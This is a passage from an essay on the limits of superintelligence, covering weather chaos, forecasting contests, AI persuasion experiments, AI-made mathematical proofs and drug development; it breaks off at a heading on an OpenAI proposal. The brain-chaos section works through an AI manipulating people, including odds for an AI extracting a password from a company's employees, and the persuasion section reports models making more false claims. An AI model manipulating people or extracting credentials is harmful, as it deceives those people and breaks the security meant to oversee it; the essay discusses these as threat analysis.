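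Newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, don't clearly solve the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics model. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales. However, the test was limited to a single starting date, and in three of the models the differences between forecasts at a scale of 400 kilometres were already as large as they could get, leaving little growth to observe. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences, but they did not grow as expected.

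Researchers disagree about what the missing growth means. Palmer regards it as a gap in the models' physics and a reason for caution. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider it an advantage for forecasting large weather patterns a few days ahead, but a likely fault in models of long-term climate. Vonich and Hakim suggest that it may not be a fault if small-scale errors matter less than Lorenz thought.

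Some older work supports the same conclusion. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in forecasts of two winter storms the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, so errors in the large patterns may often spoil a forecast before errors from small eddies can. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in an idealised two-dimensional fluid, interactions among many motions can even make the large ones more predictable. None of these studies produced forecasts issued in advance that stayed useful for three weeks or more, which would be the best test.

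Either way, there is only modest room to extend forecasts of individual days. If the older estimates are right, a superintelligence with far better instruments could extend today's ten-day range by perhaps one or two weeks. If Vonich and Hakim are right, it might reach a month, given data that nobody yet knows how to obtain.

Averages and probabilities remain predictable for longer. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015) point out in *Living with the butterfly effect* that forecasts can extend past two weeks at suitable scales, such as averages over large areas and long periods. Weather services also run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and a wide spread among the results indicates that the atmosphere is in an unpredictable phase. Palmer reports that relief agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster when the forecast probability passes a threshold they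 set in advance. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could become better than people at predicting such statistics, except in systems whose statistics themselves change chaotically.

### Prediction and control

Heninger draws the broader conclusion from pinball that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. In the longest reply in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter objects that prediction is not control. Heninger's own description of skilled players supports the objection. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the bumpers as much as they can. Another participant quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. Skilled players can therefore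 reach very high scores even though no one can predict the ball's path for long.

Control is possible even among the bumpers if corrections come often enough. Suppose a controller measures the system and corrects it to within an error e, then waits a time t before the next correction. In the meantime the error grows to

e × exp(rt),

and the controller succeeds as long as this stays below the tolerance. If a player could somehow nudge Heninger's ball to within a millimetre of the intended path after every bounce, the error at the next disc would be about 5 millimetres, or somewhat more for a glancing hit. It would be no larger after a thousand bounces than after one, so the 12-bounce limit would not matter.

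The LessWrong reply adds that speed, good prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is highly chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. A pendulum can balance upside down without any measurement if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough.

In its wiki, AI Impacts makes the case for a low ceiling more carefully, applying it only to skills that depend on predicting chaotic motion. Whether a task requires such prediction depends largely on the chances to act along the way. Someone betting on where a pinball will be after 20 bounces needs a long forecast if they can't touch the ball, as does a farmer who must decide today what to plant for next month's weather. The same test applies to other systems that may be chaotic, including brains and societies.

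Control also fails when corrections come too slowly. If the pinball player could act only once every five bounces, an error of one millimetre would grow to more than three metres, which is longer than the table.

Finally, the controller may be too weak. A mature hurricane releases heat at about 6 × 10^14 watts, roughly 30 times the rate at which humanity uses energy, so nobody could stop one by force. But chaos magnifies small pushes just as it magnifies forecast errors. If differences double every day and a half, a push made ten days ahead has about 100 times the effect of one made at the last moment, and a push made 15 days ahead has about 1,000 times. To choose the right push, however, the controller has to forecast its consequences over the whole period, and it couldn't distinguish the effects of a push smaller than the errors in the starting data from the effects of those errors. A longer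 forecast would therefore make weather control easier without removing the limit.

Reducing the damage may be more practical than controlling the storm. The LessWrong reply suggests changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. That plan requires knowing where hurricanes tend to strike, but not when the next one will form.

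## Predicting and persuading people

Nobody has equations for a person's life or a country's politics like those meteorologists have for the atmosphere. Most of what is known about the limits of predicting people comes from contests in which many forecasters attempt the same questions. Persuasion depends partly on prediction, because a persuader who can foresee a listener's reaction can choose a better argument.

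### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known contest to predict how individual lives turn out. It used a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, home visits and tests between the child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. They could build models from the outcomes for half the families, while the organisers withheld the rest for scoring. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

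The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average every time).

Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for a perfect set of predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship. They scored about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, for eviction, and for whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than when guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

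The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. This model beat many of the entries, and the best entries were only slightly better than it.

Forecasts of rare events can be useful even when their R² is low. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance, and a forecaster knows which group each family is in. The forecaster's R² would be only about 0.03, because most families in the riskier group still keep their homes. But a charity with limited funds could use the forecast to identify the families who were five times as likely to need help.

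### Why the predictions failed

Poor methods are unlikely to have caused these errors. The teams used many different techniques, yet for every outcome even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Nearly every team also predicted poorly for the same families, especially when a child had unusually high or low grades.

The remaining explanations are the data and chance. The data left out genes and location for privacy reasons, and nothing in them could reveal what would happen to a family after the child turned nine. The outcomes were self-reported, so misreporting also limited the possible score. If 30% of the variation in reported grades came from misreporting, even someone who knew every child's true grades could not score above 0.7. With about six variables for every family whose outcomes were visible, a model could hardly learn subtle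 combinations of them.

In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families. They found that the survey had missed some important influences and measured others badly, and that still others had not yet occurred when the children were nine. Interviews like these can show that each problem contributes to the error, but not how much.

Larger samples help, though perhaps not greatly. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec, a system similar to a language model, on the health and work records of millions of Danes. In a test group aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, it predicted who would die with about 78% accuracy. But death depends heavily on age and illness, so we can't infer from this result how well registry data would predict evictions or grades.

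Twins provide better evidence about chance. In 2013 Nicholas Shakeshaft and colleagues compared British twins' results in national exams at age 16. They attributed 58% of the variation to genes and 36% to surroundings that the twins shared, which leaves little for accidents that affect only one twin. With the right information, school grades may therefore be much more predictable than an R² of 0.2 suggests. But some of that information doesn't exist in advance, because shared surroundings include events such as a parent's death or a bad new school when the twins are 13. And nobody can yet measure most of the genetic influence from DNA. Chance probably matters more for layoffs, which depend on how the employer fares.

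### AI and the best human forecasters

The usual human standard for predicting public events such as elections and wars is the superforecasters, people who were consistently among the most accurate in tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in the early 2010s. AI systems were clearly less accurate than skilled people in mid-2025, but by late 2026 the two were too close to tell which was better.

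The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
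| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, nor is the change between them. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

On another test, ForecastBench, an AI system has ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus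 contest, in which people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander treats forecasting as a test of whether the human level is special. He expects it to become clear within a year or two whether AI forecasters level off near the best humans or keep improving. They only matched the best humans in 2026, so their record is still too short to tell.

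Tournament scores may also be too imprecise to detect a useful lead. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is always 50%. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25, and one who always says 55% averages 0.2525. It would take about 3,100 questions to tell them apart as reliably as in a standard medical trial, but the spring contest had 297, according to Metaculus. Yet a trader who pays 50 cents for a bet worth 55 cents makes an average profit of 10%.

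The same problem makes it hard to interpret a result reported in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and none had reliably beaten that price. Forecasters may be unable to improve much on the price, or there may be too few questions to detect an improvement.

### Longer forecasts and unusual questions

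Forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that political experts' predictions approached chance at about five years. The decline depends on the subject, though. In 2023 he and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders.

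Contests with AI provide little evidence about such long periods, because every question in the spring Metaculus contest had an answer by May. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes, and nobody can check the forecasts before 2040. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this extends to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

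Machines can make good forecasts far more common even without being more accurate. One of the answers about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and thousands of dollars.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

People, unlike storms, react to predictions about themselves. If traders learn that a share worth $100 today will be worth $110 tomorrow, they buy it today until the price is close to $110, so the predicted rise doesn't happen tomorrow.

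The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At that rate, the money would have grown to more than $100 billion in another seven months. The founder did not expect this growth to continue, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. Profit in a market depends on outperforming other traders, so a superintelligence that traded against its equals might earn very little.

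Some forecasts can allow for their own effect. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a traffic jam makes drivers avoid the road, so that the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. An announcement of 80% would reduce the probability to 32%, but an announcement of 50% would make it 50%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's reactions change without jumps as the forecast changes. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

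### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points more than they did without persuasion.

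Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. The later stages of training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the listener, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point.

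The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence, but it made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models probably made more false claims because they were making more claims overall, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether several groups of people could persuade as well as newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in text conversations about British policy. Most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

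| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. In the studies that included the debaters, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI average.

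The AI's lead came mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, the experiment is evidence of speed superintelligence in persuasion but not of quality superintelligence.

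AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinions faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

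### Whether persuasion levels off

Both studies suggest diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, a hundredfold increase adds only 3.2. The 2025 study found no reliable gain from size among models that companies had trained in their own ways. It also estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. The AI systems in the 2026 study moved opinions by about 14 points on average, so another year of progress brought no obvious jump, although the studies used different issues and comparison groups.

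Each extra claim also adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4 points would take a total of more than 110 claims. People also have limited time to read. At a typical reading speed, six of the AI's replies take seven or eight minutes, and ten times as much text would take more than an hour. A smarter persuader would have to find better claims, and we can't tell from the experiments how much better claims could get.

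One conversation between strangers also cannot show what a long relationship could do. If 40% of an effect remains after each month and repeated effects add up, monthly conversations could never achieve more than about 1.7 times the effect of one. Under the same assumptions, daily conversations could achieve more than 30 times the effect, which would exceed the whole 100-point scale. The effects must therefore stop adding up this way at some point, but nobody knows where. People also trust a friend or a doctor more than a stranger, and an AI companion might earn similar trust over the years.

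An AI that chose what people read could change their views without winning arguments. In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. Their beliefs and attitudes shifted on several subjects, then largely shifted back after the payments ended. A system that controlled someone's news, search results and messages for years would have far more influence than any chatbot in these experiments, but much of that influence would come from the control and not from intelligence.

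### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. At many other tasks, they think a high level of error is unavoidable and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

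The first prediction has held so far. Alexander, who usually disagrees with the pair, says he has found no decisive argument against it. But AI went from clearly worse than humans to level with them in about a year, and a tie on a few hundred questions could hide a lead that would be valuable in practice.

The second prediction has not really been tested, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't against one's interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly is. If it is read more broadly, as a claim that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, it looks weaker, because AI beat well-prepared experts by a clear margin. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people had to compete without their tools. Copying and pasting was disabled, so the debaters could not use prepared text, and a team with a good library of facts might have closed much of the gap. AI would still be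 much cheaper and able to talk to far more people at once.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that a superintelligence would predict only modestly better than people, because chaos and the number of possible futures limit prediction even with enormous computing power. But it concedes that a small advantage can be enough to dominate a market, as when a trader sees five seconds further ahead than others.

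Small changes in the vote can also decide elections. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million, a margin of 0.009 percentage points. An AI that persuaded only a small fraction of the people it reached could therefore decide a close election, if it reached enough people and the other side had nothing similar.

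Reaching people is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that few people outside a paid study would argue about policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes. If both sides used equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, but the companies supplying it could still tilt the result by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

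### Chaos in the brain

A statistical edge helps less when someone needs one particular person to do one particular thing. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos may protect people from this kind of manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always. If this chaos amplifies tiny uncertainties enough to affect decisions, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term control difficult. It would also be harder to simulate the person's brain and test what to say on the simulation.

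Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Much of human behaviour is predictable, since most people turn up for work and answer when someone says their name. Confidence tricksters deceive people without any model of the brain, and a manipulator can adjust as a conversation goes on, just as a pinball player can respond to the ball without foreseeing its whole path.

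The argument is strongest for long plans that leave no chance to adjust. If ten people must each react as expected, and each does so 90% of the time, the plan works only 35% of the time. The argument is weakest when persuading any one of many people is enough. Suppose an AI wants a password from a company with 100 employees, and each has a 2% chance of giving it away. The chance that at least one does is 87%, even though the AI can't predict which one. If the company instead requires two specific people to approve every login, the chance falls to one in 2,500, as long as the AI can't use the first person to persuade the second.

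## Mathematics and medicine: what more intelligence adds to research

How much a superintelligence could speed up research depends partly on how researchers check their answers. A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, but a doctor testing a drug has to give it to patients and wait. AI transformed research mathematics in about six months during 2026, while a new drug still typically takes more than a decade to develop.

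### The proofs of 2026

In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have matched any one of these results in a few months.

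AI solved much harder problems the next year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first to May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that this took 10,000 agents, 88 hours and millions of dollars of computing.

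On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, or roughly 9%. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

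A proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed on 18 October. The 1991 conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof, which covers every number of dimensions and which the company had checked in Lean within a day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

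The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the zeta function, which is connected to how the prime numbers are spread out, equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. If it is true, it limits, among other things, the error in a standard formula for counting primes. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate of that number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

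Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model tried to prove the hypothesis in August. It failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had developed with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers.

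*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help.

### Headroom above human mathematicians

Many of the best mathematicians of the past 160 years had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without proving it, so human performance at proving theorems was clearly well below the ceiling. It is harder to say how far below. The October model made no reported progress on about nine tenths of the problems it tried, so it did not appear to be near the ceiling either.

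Some of the AI advantage may be speed rather than a kind of thinking that people cannot do. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long, and he says it is far from ready. If he can complete it, one person will have solved the hardest problem of the series within months or years of the AI.

Sheer capacity probably matters too. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts the length of Alpöge's proof at 250,000 pages. Someone working through ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it. But Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously, so the length may reflect haste more than the difficulty of the problem.

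He also says that he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found the right way to carry them over to the hypothesis, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

People posed all the famous problems on this list and decided they were worth solving. Choosing good questions is a separate skill, and the evidence about AI's ability to do it is mixed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed, without prompting, that an expected effect might not exist, which people do more freely. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their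 own, so they may have underrated some good but unfamiliar ideas.

Theory-building is also hard to judge. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant subjects. Alpöge's proof may contain either, but experts told Quanta they couldn't make sense of his outline. An earlier AI proof gives more reason for optimism. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from where they would cause the largest errors in estimates of the number of primes. Human experts have since worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

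A model can use a proof checker to test within hours whether a proof is valid. No comparable test exists for a question or a theory, whose value becomes clear only as other people use it, often over decades. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), a mathematician's account, suggests that producing proofs may no longer be much of a bottleneck. So even in mathematics, part of the work runs at human speed, at least as long as people are meant to understand the results.

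### From a molecule to a medicine

Drug development has slow steps that trusting the machine would not remove. The table follows a typical new drug through development. The figures for the first two stages come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, and the rest come from the industry group BIO's 2021 study of trials in the previous decade.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that advance | What better thinking could change |
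|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, then find and refine a molecule that acts on it | 4.5 years | 51% | Make it much shorter |
| Safety tests before trials | Animals and cell cultures receive the drug | 1 year | 69% | Replace some animal tests |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy, take it to establish a safe dose | 2.3 years | 52% | Predict side effects, so that fewer drugs fail |
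| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, in the first real test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | Pick better targets, so that fewer drugs fail |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3.3 years | 58% | Make drugs strong enough to need smaller trials |
| Review | Regulators examine the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% | Speed up the paperwork |

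The whole path takes about 16 years, and fewer than 3 projects in 100 complete it. If AI made discovery instant but the drugs were no better, each would still need 11.5 years and have only an 8% chance of approval once it entered phase 1.

Fewer failures would help more. About 13 drugs now enter trials for each one that regulators approve. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would cut that to about six. Doubling it seems feasible, because Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics had already linked the target to the disease. Researchers had developed those drugs without special technology, by choosing targets that were more likely to matter in the disease.

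A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial to show that it works. Detecting a one-point rise in a 50% recovery rate takes 78,000 patients, while detecting a rise to 70% takes fewer than 200. But testing for rare side effects takes just as many people however effective the drug is. About 3,000 have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Showing that a drug protects people for five years also means waiting five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome.

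### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months instead of the usual four or five years. The first volunteers took it in late 2021, and the first phase 2 results came three years later.

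That trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising but far from conclusive, because fewer than 20 people took the highest dose and the disease develops over years.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, much better than the usual rate, though definitions of success differ between studies. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs with a 29% success rate would do at least that well about a third of the time, so this result is not yet evidence that AI picks better targets.

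Later results are mixed. In 2025 Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit failed to last. That December, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists had found with extensive computer simulation, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its target belongs to a family of proteins that researchers already understood well, so the success is better evidence that AI and simulation can help find drug molecules than that they can help explain the biology of disease.

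### Marginal returns to intelligence

This pattern fits the question Dario Amodei raised in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about which other inputs become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He framed it in terms of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. His five answers, which are used in *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, all apply to drugs.

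One limit on what more intelligence can add to medical research is the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and tumours grow at their own pace. Another is the need for data, such as measurements of how a protein behaves in living patients. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic for even a very good mind to predict far ahead. Human constraints include laws, the need for volunteers to consent, and patients who don't take their pills. Physical law also limits what any treatment or instrument can do.

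Suppose thinking takes up 40% of a ten-year project and experiments take up the rest. If thinking became instant, the project would still take six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here again, with time spent waiting for experiments in place of serial computation.

But the six years depend on which experiments researchers choose. Suppose they run four 18-month experiments in sequence. A better theorist might see that one is unnecessary and that two of the others can run at the same time, which cuts the total to three years. If a better instrument then shortens each experiment to 12 months, the total falls to two years. The theorist may also pick more promising projects. If the success rate rises from one project in ten to one in four, the work behind each success falls from 100 project-years to eight.

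Amodei guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that a few discoveries drive much of that progress and that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists first noticed the DNA repeats now called CRISPR in 1987, but nobody turned the bacterial system behind them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. The delay came partly from a shortage of data about how the system worked and partly from a shortage of people who saw what it might be good for. Amodei's forecast depends on the second kind of delay being common, which is plausible but hard to measure.

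### Harder ideas and longer queues

Past increases in research effort have brought disappointing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the rate of progress per researcher in several fields. For the US economy as a whole, that rate has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. In drug development, research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2015 while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to a fifth, so yearly output less than doubled.

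Researchers may have found the easiest drugs first, but tighter regulation probably contributed too, and new drugs have to compete with good, cheap old ones. More importantly, Bloom and colleagues measured what happens when a field adds more people of roughly the same ability. Their finding is a reason to expect less from collective superintelligence, especially from millions of copies of one model. It is much weaker evidence about the returns to better thinking, because no field has ever been able to hire scientists who were nine times better.

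There are early signs that AI is moving research bottlenecks to later stages such as testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported substantial demand for checking AI output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that AI helps much less at the laboratory bench.

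The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. A longer backlog can be useful, since a laboratory can choose better ideas from 50 than from five, but only if somebody can tell which are best before testing them. At present scientists seem to make much of that judgement themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT, and found that they often asked it for broad directions but typically supplied the specific research question or idea themselves.

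### Ways around the waiting

Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around the other factors over time, even if it never removes them. The most ambitious way is simulation, since a good enough model of the human body would let researchers test a drug in an afternoon. Biologists are a long way from building one. In 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to 493 genes, whereas a human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Researchers would also have to compare a model of the body with real patients before relying on it, so the first drugs to benefit would still need full trials.

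Better measurements can shorten a trial by replacing a slow outcome with an early sign of it. In the 1990s, tests for the amount of HIV in the blood let doctors judge a treatment within months instead of waiting to see who died. But the sign may mislead. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial later found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo. A superintelligence might find more reliable signs than people have, but proving that a sign is reliable takes at least one long trial.

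Researchers can also test many treatments at once. The British RECOVERY trial compared several COVID-19 treatments with a single group of patients on ordinary care, and within about three months it showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Such trials need many patients, so they are much harder to run for rare diseases.

The development of the COVID-19 vaccines came close to a real test of instant thinking. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, thanks to years of earlier work on related viruses. A superintelligence could have saved at most those two days on the design. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, far sooner than the usual decade. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for factories before anyone knew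 whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial of 30,000 people produced the 196 cases needed for a clear answer within months. The time savings came mostly from money, urgency and how common the disease was. A drug to prevent dementia would have the same money and urgency only if governments chose to provide them, and researchers would still have to wait for healthy participants to grow old.

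## OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence: how beliefs about ceilings shape policy

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Such an agreement would have little effect if AI reached a natural limit below the agreed one, so arguments about policy often depend on unstated beliefs about natural limits.

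### What OpenAI proposed

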